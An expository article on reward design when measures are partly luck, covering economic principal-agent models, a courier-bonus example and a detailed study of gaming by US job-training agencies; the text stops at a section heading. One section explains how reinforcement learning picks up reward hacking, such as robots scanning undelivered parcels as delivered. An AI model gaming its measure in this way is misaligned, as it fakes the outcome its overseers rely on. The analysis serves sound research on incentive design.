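# Reward design when outcome measures are only partly under the agent's control

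## Rewarding results that are partly luck: terms and a model

Reward design is the choice of what to measure in an agent's work and how much reward to attach to it. Economists treat it as part of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here called the designer) wants an agent to do something but cannot watch every step. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same choice when they pick the score that a system learns to raise. Designers in both fields tend to reward results because results are easier to record than effort, but most results depend on more than the agent. An agency that trains unemployed people does not control whether local employers hire them, and a company's share price moves with the whole market.

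Suppose a courier firm wants customers to receive their parcels, so it pays its drivers a bonus for each parcel recorded as delivered on the first visit. A driver can honestly raise the count somewhat by planning the round well, messaging ahead and waiting a minute at the door. But the count depends far more on whether customers are at home, which is up to them. The driver's only other way to raise it is to leave the parcel on the step and scan it as delivered. This almost always works, but the customer may come home to a soaked box or no parcel.

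In this example, the *outcome* the designer wants is a customer with the parcel in hand. The *measure* is the recorded quantity on which the reward depends, here the first-visit scan. A measure is a *proxy* when it is used in place of an outcome that is unobserved, observed late or expensive to observe. The driver has only *partial control* because honest work determines only part of the measure. *Noise* is the variation in the measure that the driver cannot influence. *Distortion* is a separate defect, a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the outcome. A *shortcut* is an action that raises the measure without a matching rise in the outcome, such as leaving the parcel on the step. *Gaming* a measure means taking shortcuts because the measure carries a reward.

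Three more terms come from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule, learned or given, that an agent uses to choose its actions. For example, a driver's policy might be to ring, wait and leave a card, or to drop the parcel and scan it. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions, and those followed by higher reward become more likely. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a trained AI system games its measure.

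Managers knew about this problem long before it arose in computing. The management scholar Steven Kerr published the best-known statement of it in 1975. An updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), observes that many organisations reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in the original wording quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that the more familiar version, that a measure used as a target ceases to be a good measure, is not Goodhart's. It adds that Goodhart, who had been chief economist at the Bank of England, was hardly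 in a position to condemn targets in general.

One of Kerr's cases has the same structure as the parcels. A large American insurer judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little wrote angry letters, while those who received too much often kept quiet. The physician's statement frequently left it unclear which of two operations the patient had undergone, and writing to ask would have hurt the staff's performance on another standard, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the office rule, which was to pay out when in doubt.

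Kerr's other cases vary in how strong their evidence is. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 if they found the person incapacitated and $125 if they did not, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The difference in fees may not explain this high rate, since people may seldom start such proceedings without good cause, and Kerr has no figure for what the same examiners would have found on equal fees. Anecdotes like this show that the incentive existed, but one needs a model to see how large the damage could be and what a designer could do about it.

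### Two actions and one measure

Let *e* be the agent's honest effort and *g* the effort the agent spends on the shortcut. Each unit of honest effort produces an outcome worth 1, so honest effort *e* has value *e*. The shortcut produces nothing of value. Both raise the measure:

measure = k·e + s·g + noise

Here *k* is how far a unit of honest effort moves the measure, and *s* is how far a unit of effort on the shortcut moves it. For the driver, *k* is small and *s* is large. Effort costs the agent ½(e² + g²), so each further unit is harder than the one before. The agent receives a fixed base pay plus *b* times the measure, where *b* is the *reward strength*, or how much the reward changes for each unit of change in the measure. This is a special case of a model in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001), a survey of the economic theory of incentives.

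The agent increases honest effort until the expected reward added by one more unit, bk, equals the marginal disutility of that effort, *e*, so e = bk. The same reasoning for the shortcut gives g = bs.

The designer, who knows that the agent will respond in this way, wants the value of the work to exceed its costs by as much as possible. Base pay only moves money from one side to the other, so it drops out of the sum. What remains is the value of honest effort, bk, less the cost of effort, ½b²(k² + s²), less one further item if the agent dislikes risk. A bonus on a noisy measure makes income uncertain, and a cautious agent will demand compensation for that. In the standard version of the model the compensation comes to ½rvb², where *v* is the variance of the noise and *r* is the agent's risk aversion. Together:

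surplus = bk − ½b²(k² + s² + rv)

This is largest when

b = k / (k² + s² + rv)

and at that reward strength the surplus is k² / 2(k² + s² + rv). Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the general formula for any number of tasks, of which this is the case with two.

Some numbers make the formula easier to read.

| Situation | k | s | rv | Reward strength b | Honest effort | Shortcut effort | Surplus |
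|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, no shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half control, no shortcut | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 (best) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half control, risk-averse agent | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 (best) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half control, shortcut open | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 (best) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Half control, shortcut open | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 |
| Half control, shortcut open | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

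With full control and no shortcut, the designer sets the reward strength b to 1, the agent does one unit of honest work, and the surplus is 0.5. If the agent's control is halved and nothing else changes, the designer doubles b to 2, which returns honest effort to 1 and the surplus to 0.5. So when the agent is indifferent to risk and has no shortcut, the right response to weak control over the measure is a stronger reward, and no surplus is lost.

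That advice reverses when the agent can use the shortcut. With k = 0.5 and s = 1, the best reward strength drops to 0.4, honest effort to 0.2, and the surplus to 0.1, a fifth of what full control allowed. A designer might respond to the low honest effort by raising b to 2, as in the case without a shortcut. This would restore honest effort to 1 but also raise effort on the shortcut to 2. The total cost of effort would then be 2.5 against an outcome worth 1, giving a surplus of −1.5. Any reward strength above 0.8, including the b = 1 that was ideal under full control, leaves the two parties worse off together than no bonus would.

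Changing the reward strength *b* scales both kinds of effort together, so the ratio of shortcut effort to honest effort is always s/k. Here the agent puts twice as much effort into the shortcut as into the work, however strong the bonus. To change that ratio, a designer has to change the measure or make the shortcut more costly. If the courier firm required a photograph of the customer's open door, and this made the shortcut four times as costly to the driver, the best reward strength would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the surplus from 0.1 to 0.25. Shortcuts can also do harm, which the model so far leaves out. If each unit of shortcut effort destroyed half a unit of value, through soaked and stolen parcels, the best reward strength without the photograph requirement would be zero.

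The same algebra suggests why Goodhart's regularities collapse. Before the bonus, a conscientious driver on hourly pay has no reason to scan a parcel left on the step, so scans and satisfied customers go together in the old records, and the scan looks like an excellent measure. Those records contain no information about *s*, because nobody had a motive to spend effort on the shortcut until the bonus was introduced.

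The model so far assumes that reward rises linearly with the measure. Real schemes often have steps, floors and ceilings, which create further incentive problems. Gibbons describes a contract that pays a lump sum once the year's output passes a hurdle. An agent who clears the hurdle in October gains nothing from more work until January. Gibbons also repeats an example from earlier work about the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm.

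### When all effort comes from one budget

In the model so far, time on the shortcut does not make honest work any harder. But drivers have a fixed number of hours, so time on the shortcut leaves less for honest work. Suppose the driver has one unit of effort to divide, with k = 0.5 and s = 1 as before. Moving effort from honest work to the shortcut always raises the measure, so with any positive bonus the driver puts the whole unit into the shortcut. The outcome falls to zero, whether b is 2 or 0.01. With b = 0, the driver gains nothing from the shortcut, has no reason to refuse the firm's instructions, and puts the whole unit into honest work.

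So the agent puts all its effort into whichever action moves the measure more. If *k* were slightly larger than *s*, even a small bonus would lead the agent to put all its effort into honest work. When *k* is slightly smaller, no effort goes into honest work, the outcome vanishes, and lowering the bonus doesn't help the designer until it reaches zero.

The most influential paper on the subject, Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), addresses a puzzle. The economic theory of the time implied that employers should tie pay to performance far more often than they do. That theory gave the agent a single task and treated incentive pay as a compromise between motivating the agent and sparing the agent risk. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent has several tasks and chooses how much effort to put into each, at a private cost. The efforts produce a benefit for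 the principal, which may go unrecorded, and a set of signals, each of which contains random error. The wage is a fixed sum plus a weighted total of the signals. Incentive pay in this model also influences how the agent divides attention among the tasks, an effect the single-task theory missed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but no contract can measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job with none of these is worth nothing to the homeowner. They also assume that the burden of the work on the builder depends only on total effort, and that the builder is content to work up to some number of hours without a bonus.

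The homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, with no bonus or penalty for finishing on time. Under a bonus, the builder gives up the bonus money that each hour of careful work could have earned if spent on finishing sooner. The builder therefore spends no time on care, and the job is worthless. Under a penalty for finishing on time, the builder neglects the schedule and works less overall. Under a fixed price, the builder works the hours that come willingly, does not mind how they are divided between care and speed, and follows the homeowner's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed price is best even if the builder does not mind risk at all.

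The proof depends on its assumptions. If the builder would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed price would buy nothing. If careless work still had some value, or if care and speed competed less directly for the same hours, the best bonus might be small and positive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula covers such cases. The best reward on the measured task falls, and can drop below zero, when doing more of that task makes the unmeasured one harder, and it rises when the two tasks make each other easier. For example, a driver who plans the round well arrives when people are in and has time to wait at the door, so a bonus that encouraged planning would do no harm.

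Holmstrom and Milgrom point to a few patterns in real contracts that fit the theory. Home remodelling contracts seldom contain a bonus or penalty for timely completion, while commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily, often do. They also mention a rival explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design, and this would void such a clause anyway. In American fast food, franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically have no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Franchisees have reason to look after the long-run value of their stores because they own it. Salaried managers don't own that value, and a strong bonus on this month's sales would draw their attention away from maintaining it. These observations agree with the theory, but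 nobody had varied the contracts to test it, and franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

Instead of paying everyone a flat wage, an employer can split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two jobs should differ as much as possible in how measurable they are, even when the workers are equally able. The employer can also forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict tight rules on what staff may do during office hours where performance is hard to measure, and looser rules for salespeople on commission, whose pay already gives them a reason to return to the firm's business.

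A flat wage does not always remove the incentive, either. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a teacher without a bonus may still drill pupils for the test, because good scores make the teacher look talented, which brings a better salary later. Their paper calls these implicit incentives. Because they operate outside the contract, a designer who cancels the bonus lowers *b*, but not to zero.

A flat wage works on the builder because the builder arrives with some willingness to do the job properly. A system under reinforcement learning has only the policy that its earlier training gave it. If every action earns the same reward, training does not make any action more likely relative to the others, so a flat reward amounts to no further training.

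### Distortion is costly even without risk

Before the 1990s, economists mostly thought of imperfect measures as noisy ones. On that view, rewarding results is a problem because luck makes the agent's income vary, so there is no problem if the agent does not mind risk. The textbook solution, as Gibbons describes it, is to sell the agent the whole business for a fixed fee. The agent then keeps everything the work brings in and has every reason to do it well.

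That solution needs a contract on the outcome itself. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract that bases the agent's pay on something other than the principal's objective will not in general produce the best possible incentives, even when the agent is risk-neutral. In the two-action model, this case is the table row with rv = 0 and a surplus of 0.1. All the loss in that row comes from the shortcut, and it would be just as large with an agent who didn't mind risk.

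Another row of the table, with half control, no shortcut, and a risk-averse agent (rv = 1), has the same reward strength and the same surplus. The terms s² and rv appear next to each other in the formula for the best *b*, and a designer who looked only at the resulting contract could not tell which of them had weakened it. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that one can choose the cost of manipulating a measure so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random error. The waste takes a different form, though, because the designer pays a risk-averse agent to bear risk, while an agent with a shortcut spends real effort on something useless.

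Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later made these the two properties that describe a measure. Distortion can be defined exactly as an angle on a chart with honest effort along one axis and shortcut effort along the other. An arrow for the outcome lies along the honest axis, and an arrow for the measure, with k = 0.5 and s = 1, leans about 63 degrees away from it. Gibbons shows that when risk plays no part, the best reward strength *b* is the outcome arrow's length divided by the measure arrow's length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Here that is 0.894 × 0.447, or 0.4. The lengths are only a matter of units, so a designer who counts parcels in dozens can raise *b* to compensate. Changing *b* cannot make up for the angle, which limits the best surplus to the full-control surplus multiplied by the square of the cosine, or 0.5 × 0.2 =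 0.1.

People often choose a measure by how closely it has followed the outcome in the past. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, calls this a persistent confusion. A division's accounting profit and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager whose pay depends on this year's profit will neglect the long-run decisions that the share price reflects. In the parcel example, first-visit scans and happy customers both go up in weeks when many people are at home, so the correlation comes almost entirely from something the driver does not affect. As Gibbons puts it, "alignment is more important than noise", because a bonus should be judged by the actions it brings about.

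The evidence on noise loosely supports the same conclusion. If risk were the main drawback of incentive pay, bonuses should be weaker in work where luck plays a larger part. Economists have looked for that pattern in executive pay, sharecropping and franchising. The survey *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds that the studies do not support it, and some show the opposite. This suggests that luck is a smaller problem for reward designers than distortion, though it does not show that distortion explains the strength of bonuses.

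Strong rewards can work very well where the angle is small. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windscreens and switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose, partly because the installers worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted people who liked it. An installer controls most of the result, and a badly fitted windscreen is easy to spot. Strong rewards worked badly at the car-repair shops of the American retailer Sears, where mechanics earned commission on the profit from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into paying for repairs they did not need, California officials prepared to close the shops across the state, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992. Both schemes tied a strong reward to a measure that anyone could count, but the mechanics, unlike the installers, could raise the measure by giving advice that customers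 had no means to check.

### What noise does to a system that learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximize average reward, so the system has no dislike of risk, *r* is zero, and the term *rv* disappears. Luck in the measure still matters because it makes learning harder, which the economic model leaves out. The agent in that model knows *k* and *s* from the start, whereas a learning system has to find out by trial and error which actions raise the measure, and luck makes small improvements hard to detect.

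In a version of the parcel example, a program sends out delivery robots and learns from the first-visit scans. Its present policy succeeds half the time, because half the customers are at home. A more careful policy, with better routes and advance messages to customers, succeeds 52% of the time. Dropping the parcel on the step and scanning it succeeds 95% of the time. How many deliveries would it take to distinguish each alternative from the present policy?

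Detecting the careful policy's honest improvement takes about 9,800 trials of each policy, more than 800 times the roughly 12 needed to detect the shortcut's gain. The author calculated these counts using the standard formula for comparing two success rates, at a 5% significance level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rates, so halving a small gain roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A gain of ten percentage points needs about 385 trials of each policy, and a gain of one point needs about 39,200.

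Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy a little after each batch of trials, without running a significance test. A true gain of two points will, on average, push the policy in the right direction from the start, but the push is small, and chance differences in who was at home may easily outweigh it in any one batch. The push towards the shortcut is more than twenty times as large and becomes clear almost at once. Training therefore picks up an effective shortcut, once the system has tried it, long before it picks up a small true gain.

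The condition "once the system has tried it" matters because a system that starts with no idea of a shortcut can learn it only by trying it by chance, which takes time if the shortcut is rare. A human driver can work out that a parcel left on the step will count as delivered without ever leaving one there. If the program left a parcel on the step by chance once in a thousand deliveries, it would need some 12,000 deliveries to collect a dozen such trials, which is about the scale on which the honest improvement also becomes visible. The designer of a learning system therefore has a chance to keep the shortcut from being learned, which an employer lacks. That chance disappears as systems explore more widely or learn enough about the world to guess what will score.

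Designers can reduce noise by collecting more trials or by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's contribution. The courier firm might subtract each street's usual share of people at home, so that a driver on a street of office workers no longer looks worse than one on a street of pensioners. The informativeness principle is contract theory's general rule for which extra information of this kind belongs in a contract, and economists have tested it mainly on the pay of chief executives.

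None of this reduces distortion. With a million deliveries and a perfect baseline, the program would learn that careful routing adds two points and, with even greater certainty, that leaving parcels on the step adds 45. This gap between the measure and the outcome remains after the noise is gone, and theorems on proxy rewards for AI systems start from it.

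## Job-training agencies rewarded for placing people in work

In 1982 the US Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which funded training for people on low incomes or with serious difficulty finding work. More than 620 local agencies ran the programme and had wide freedom to choose whom to admit and what to teach them. Earlier programmes had relied on detailed rules, but the Labor Department judged these agencies largely by results. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces how the agencies and the department responded to each other over the next twenty years.

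The Act aimed for a return on investment in trainees' skills, which in practice means a lasting rise in their earnings, minus the cost of the training. The performance measures covered a much shorter period. In the early years, the main measures for adults were the share of trainees in work on the day they left the programme, their average hourly wage that day, and the agency's spending per trainee placed. The employment rate counted most.

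To win an award, an agency had to beat a numerical standard. For most measures, the department started from the level that three quarters of agencies had exceeded in the previous two years (Courty and Marschke, 2011, *The JTPA Incentive System*). In 1987 the starting point for the adult employment rate was 62.4%, which the department then adjusted for each agency's circumstances. The average award that year was worth 7% of an agency's budget, and the largest was worth more than half. States chose the award formula. Georgia paid the whole award for reaching the standard, while Illinois paid more for better results, up to 40% above it.

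Little of this money went to staff pay. States allowed agencies to spend up to 30% of an award on it, but only three of 30 agencies in one survey did so. Managers still had reasons to want the awards. A larger budget paid for more training, good scores helped managers' careers, and the mayors who oversaw many agencies liked to advertise those scores.

The standards applied to averages, so an agency that cared only about its score would have enrolled only its most promising applicant and left the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi reserved part of its award money for agencies that spent at least 85% of their budgets, apparently to prevent this.

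### Levels and gains

All the employment and wage measures recorded a level, such as whether a trainee had a job. Congress wanted a gain, the difference between what a trainee earns (Y¹) and what the same person would have earned without the programme (Y⁰). Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) write this as Δ = Y¹ − Y⁰ in *The Performance of Performance Standards*. The agency can record Y¹, but nobody can observe Y⁰ for a person who took the training.

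Suppose two people apply for one place on a training course. A clerk who lost her job last month has an 80% chance of finding work by spring without training and 85% with it. A man who has been out of work for three years has a 20% chance without training and 45% with it. Training raises his chance five times as much as hers, but she is nearly twice as likely to count as a success, mostly because she would probably have found work without the agency. The local labour market also affects an agency's placement rate, which can fall after a factory closure even if the teaching is as good as before.

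The department once measured gains directly, at 16 agencies, by comparing trainees with randomly chosen applicants who were kept out of the program. The study took seven years and cost over $21 million. Such a study is too slow for deciding each year's awards, so the department relied on outcome levels as a proxy for gains.

### Choosing the day

Agencies had learned to exploit the timing of measurement even before JTPA. Under the previous programme they decided when to close a trainee's file, and an unemployed trainee whose file stayed open did not count as a failure. The department found that some files had stayed open for two or three years after the last contact. Under JTPA it therefore required agencies to close the file of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days.

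The agency could still pick the day within those 90 days, and the best rule for its score is simple:

- If the trainee has a job when training ends, close the file at once, because the job may not last.
- If not, wait, and close the file on the day the trainee starts a job.
- If no job has turned up by day 90, close the file and accept the failure.

Courty and Marschke found that agencies on average followed this rule. They estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower if agencies had been required to report each trainee's status on the day training ended.

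An honest agency might produce the same pattern by helping people look for work and closing their files when they found it. Courty and Marschke therefore looked at the end of the programme year, 30 June, after which the count reset to zero. At that point an agency usually had some trainees who had finished training, had no job, and still had some of their 90 days left. For example, a hypothetical agency with a standard of 64% might have closed 200 files so far and have 20 such trainees on its books.

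| Placed so far | Rate now | Rate if the agency closes the 20 files | Best move for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 68% | Close them now, since the award is safe |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | 59% | Hold them until July |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 45% | Close them now, since the award is already lost |

The 20 trainees are the same in each row, so their needs cannot explain why an agency would hold their files in one case and close them in the others. Real agencies behaved much as in the table, closing the files of unemployed trainees sooner when the agency was far above or far below the standard. This is the same kind of shifting across a year-end as at Heinz, and it is hard to explain as a way of helping trainees.

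In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) examined whether changing dates on forms was only an accounting matter or also took staff time away from useful work. They found a negative effect on the programme's true goal. The agencies that changed dates the most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. They attribute this to staff watching files for the best moment to close them, which used resources that would otherwise have gone into training. However, a badly run agency might both watch its dates and train people poorly, so this comparison across agencies is weaker evidence that gaming does harm than the June pattern is that gaming occurs.

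In 1990 the department began to replace measures taken when trainees left the programme with measures of their employment and earnings over the following 13 weeks. It also phased out the measure of cost per placement because it had concluded that this discouraged longer training. When Courty and Marschke surveyed agencies in 1994 about what had changed, nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said their staff now kept track of trainees until the follow-up date. One agency telephoned trainees at weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered counselling and placement help to anyone out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep people on. All of these agencies stopped providing such support after the third month.

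Some of this help may have had lasting benefits, and a 13-week measure is less sensitive to luck than a single day, but the agencies still knew when employment would be measured. Courty and Marschke suggest checking each trainee's employment on a random day within a long window, as tax authorities choose at random whom to audit. An agency could then raise its score only by keeping people in work throughout the window.

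### Choosing the trainees

Cream-skimming means admitting people because they will score well, whether or not training will help them much. A caseworker can do this using only the application form. If one applicant has a recent job and a school diploma and another has neither, the caseworker predicts that the first will soon be working again and offers that applicant the place.

It is not entirely clear whether JTPA caseworkers did this. One study reviewed by Heckman and colleagues, on Tennessee in 1987, estimated that the placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had enrolled at random. But the difference may partly reflect who applied, since many eligible people had steady, low-paid jobs and little interest in training, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme. A study of four agencies looked at the later steps, where staff had the most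 influence, and found that black applicants, people without a high-school education, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely to enrol even after being accepted.

In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers instead favoured applicants with lower predicted earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the people who were worst off, even though this hurt the agency's score. This is one agency out of more than 600, but it shows that staff do not always choose applicants to raise their score, even when they can.

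Cream-skimming is also not necessarily wasteful. If the people who would do well anyway also gain the most from training, an agency that picks them raises the programme's total benefit. Checking whether this is so requires knowing who gains, which the department's expensive experiment helps show.

### What the randomised experiment found

In the late 1980s, 16 agencies that had volunteered for the National JTPA Study randomly assigned about 20,000 accepted applicants to two groups, one that could use the programme and one that had to stay out of it for 18 months. Surveys recorded their work and earnings after about 18 months and, for a smaller sample, after 30 months. Because the groups differed only by chance, the difference in their average earnings estimates the gain from the programme.

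An experiment of this kind can measure the average gain for a group, but not the gain for one person. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and local agency. They calculated each group's average gain and average score on JTPA's measures, then tested whether groups with higher scores had larger gains. The table shows the difference in earnings gain, in dollars, associated with a higher score, with standard errors in brackets.

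| Measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, per $1 | −578 (304) | −1,730 (1,281) | 465 (395) | −1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later, per $1 | −4 (9) | −12 (37) | 7 (7) | −21 (32) |
| Employment rate on leaving, per 10 points | −12 (94) | −207 (393) | 254 (138) | 367 (587) |
| Employment rate 13 weeks later, per 10 points | 151 (148) | −187 (624) | 258 (249) | 1,872 (984) |

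A good proxy would have a strong positive relationship with gains from the programme for both men and women. The strongest evidence for the measures comes from men's employment, where groups with a rate ten percentage points higher after 13 weeks gained about $1,900 more over 30 months. For women, nearly all the relationships are negative. Groups of women who left the programme for jobs paying a dollar more an hour gained $578 less from it over 18 months.

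Heckman and colleagues ran the same comparisons for gains in employment, which makes 32 coefficients in all. Twenty are negative, and no measure explains more than about 12% of the variation in gains. However, only one coefficient differs from zero at the 5% significance level, which is about what chance alone would produce. The gains are also imprecise estimates for small groups, so even a good proxy would look weak. The experiment therefore gives little support to the measures as proxies, but it does not firmly establish that they were negatively related to gains. Of six earlier studies of the same question, four reached similar conclusions. The study most favourable to the measures concerned a programme that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home care.

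The same data suggest that cream-skimming made little difference to the programme's total benefit. Heckman and colleagues ranked people by earnings, separately for those offered training and those kept out of it, and compared the two groups at each percentile. The difference is the gain from training at that percentile if everyone would hold the same rank with or without training, which is a strong assumption. Women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, since they had no earnings either way. The gain for women was about $800 over 18 months from there to the 90th percentile, and larger above that. For men it was roughly flat across much of the lower half, then dipped and rose again. Where the gain is flat, picking stronger applicants does not change the total benefit.

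Comparisons between groups, which do not need that assumption, gave mixed evidence on whether favoring people who were easy to place reduced the gains from training. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months while other women lost about $900, so favoring women who were easy to place would have been wasteful. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained the most, about $2,800 over 18 months. Most of the other differences were too imprecise to interpret, and Heckman and colleagues doubt that caseworkers knew any better who would benefit.

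They conclude that cream-skimming caused at most modest gains or losses in efficiency, and that objections to it have to be based on fairness. Under the Act, agencies were supposed to serve both the people who could benefit and the people most in need. If the efficiency effects are small, an agency that concentrates on hard-to-place applicants gives up little total benefit, except perhaps when it serves people who would earn nothing with or without training.

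The experiment could not detect every effect of the rewards. If the standards made staff work harder and so added $100 to every trainee's gain, a comparison between groups would miss it. It would also miss harm from a change in services. Heckman and colleagues imagine an agency that moves one group from classroom training to help with job search, which raises the score from 20 to 40 but cuts the gain from 100 to 40. Data collected after the switch would not show this loss.

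### A before-and-after test for gaming

A measure can be a poor proxy from the start, or it can become one because people game it. Telling these apart requires data from before the reward. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose calculating the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the reward is introduced. If the correlation falls, they infer gaming. As with the courier's drivers, the shortcut affects the measure only once there is a reward. Differences in the measure then also reflect who is better at the shortcut or more willing to use it.

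Here is an invented example with four agencies. The gain per trainee stays the same throughout, and the other columns show placement rates.

| Agency | Gain per trainee | No reward | Reward, and A games its dates | No gaming, but a factory closes near D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| B | $400 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | $600 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| D | $800 | 65% | 65% | 55% |
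| Correlation with gain | | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Without a reward, an agency's placement rate is a good guide to how much it helps people, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two. When agency A learns to time its file closures, its rate rises by ten points and the correlation falls to 0.32. A factory closure near agency D lowers the correlation by the same amount, even when no agency is gaming the measure.

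Other changes that don't involve gaming can lower the correlation. If the reward led the weakest agencies to improve their training until they nearly matched the best, luck would account for more of the remaining differences in placement rates, and the correlation would fall because the scheme was working. The test can also miss gaming. If all four agencies used the same trick to add ten points to their placement rates, the correlation would stay at 0.80.

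In the published version of their paper, *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke report that data from a public-sector organisation fit their hypothesis. Sloof and van Praag later applied the test to a measure of company profit in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*. They partly addressed the problem by using a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares the change where the measure came into use with the change over the same period where it did not. If the correlation fell just as much among agencies without a reward, the economy would be a likelier cause than gaming. The later discussion of simulated agents covers a recent definition of reward hacking that also involves a change in correlation.

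Courty and Marschke conclude that a designer has to try out a measure and be ready to replace it, because old records cannot show how easily people will game it.

### Adjusting the targets

The department dealt with partial control mainly by adjusting each agency's standard. It used regression on past results to estimate a weight for each local factor, which measured how much that factor affected the outcome measure. It then multiplied the weight by the difference between the agency's value for the factor and the national average. In a worksheet for 1987 that Courty and Marschke reproduce, local unemployment is 8.8%, the national average is 8.0%, and the weight is −0.623, so the standard for the employment rate falls by half a percentage point. Because an agency has almost no influence on local unemployment, this adjustment is a baseline of the kind described earlier. New Jersey went further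 and ranked its agencies against each other, which also cancels shocks common to all of them.

The worksheet also adjusts the standard for the mix of trainees, which agencies partly choose. Each extra percentage point of welfare recipients lowers the standard by 0.276 points. For an agency with 100 trainees, replacing one other person with a welfare recipient lowers the standard by the equivalent of 0.276 of a placement. The swap therefore makes the standard easier to meet whenever the recipient's chance of finding work is less than 27.6 percentage points below the other person's. This gives the agency a reason to admit more welfare recipients. It also has a reason to choose the recipients who are easiest to place, because each one lowers the standard by the same amount.

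The Tennessee study's findings fit this reasoning. Trainees were more likely than eligible people overall to be women, welfare recipients or high-school dropouts. But among black people and among welfare recipients, two groups whose enrolment lowered the standard, trainees were much less likely to be dropouts than eligible people who did not take part. The 1987 worksheet did not adjust for schooling, so agencies could benefit from enrolling people with diplomas without facing a higher standard. This suggests that the adjustment shifted enrolment towards the credited groups but did not stop agencies from favouring better-educated people within them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study had no comparison with agencies on unadjusted standards and people also decided whether to apply.

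Adding factors would leave less room for selection, but each one requires agencies to collect more data, and the department wanted to keep the model simple. It left out employment histories for this reason. It also dropped some factors when their estimated weights had an unexpected sign. In 1988, nine of the 16 states in the experiment added a more direct remedy by rewarding agencies for enrolling target groups such as dropouts or older workers.

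The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced JTPA and introduced a measure closer to a gain, the change in a trainee's earnings from before the programme to after it. It also extended the follow-up to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. A person's own past earnings are a better baseline than a group average, but people often apply for training just after losing a job or some of their hours, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were worthless. Selection also continued under the new Act. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a book with the same title as the earlier paper, quote a 2002 report in which Congress's audit office wrote that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor in deciding who receives" services.

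Congress replaced that law with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. The new law's main measures for adults include employment in the second and fourth quarters after a trainee leaves the program and median earnings in the second quarter, and it requires a statistical model to adjust the targets. The later dates make a short-lived job less useful to an agency. But these measures again track levels rather than changes, so the adjustment model has to account for what trainees would have earned without the training.

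## Chief executives paid for luck

The Labor Department lowered a training agency's target when local unemployment was high, because it wanted to judge the agency and not the local economy. The board of a large company has the same problem with its chief executive. Shareholders want decisions that add to the company's value, but they see few of those decisions, so the board ties pay to profit or the share price. Both measures also depend on oil prices, exchange rates and the business cycle. A board can easily look these up, so executive pay is a good test of whether designers take luck out of a reward when doing so is easy.

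### Two rules for choosing what to measure

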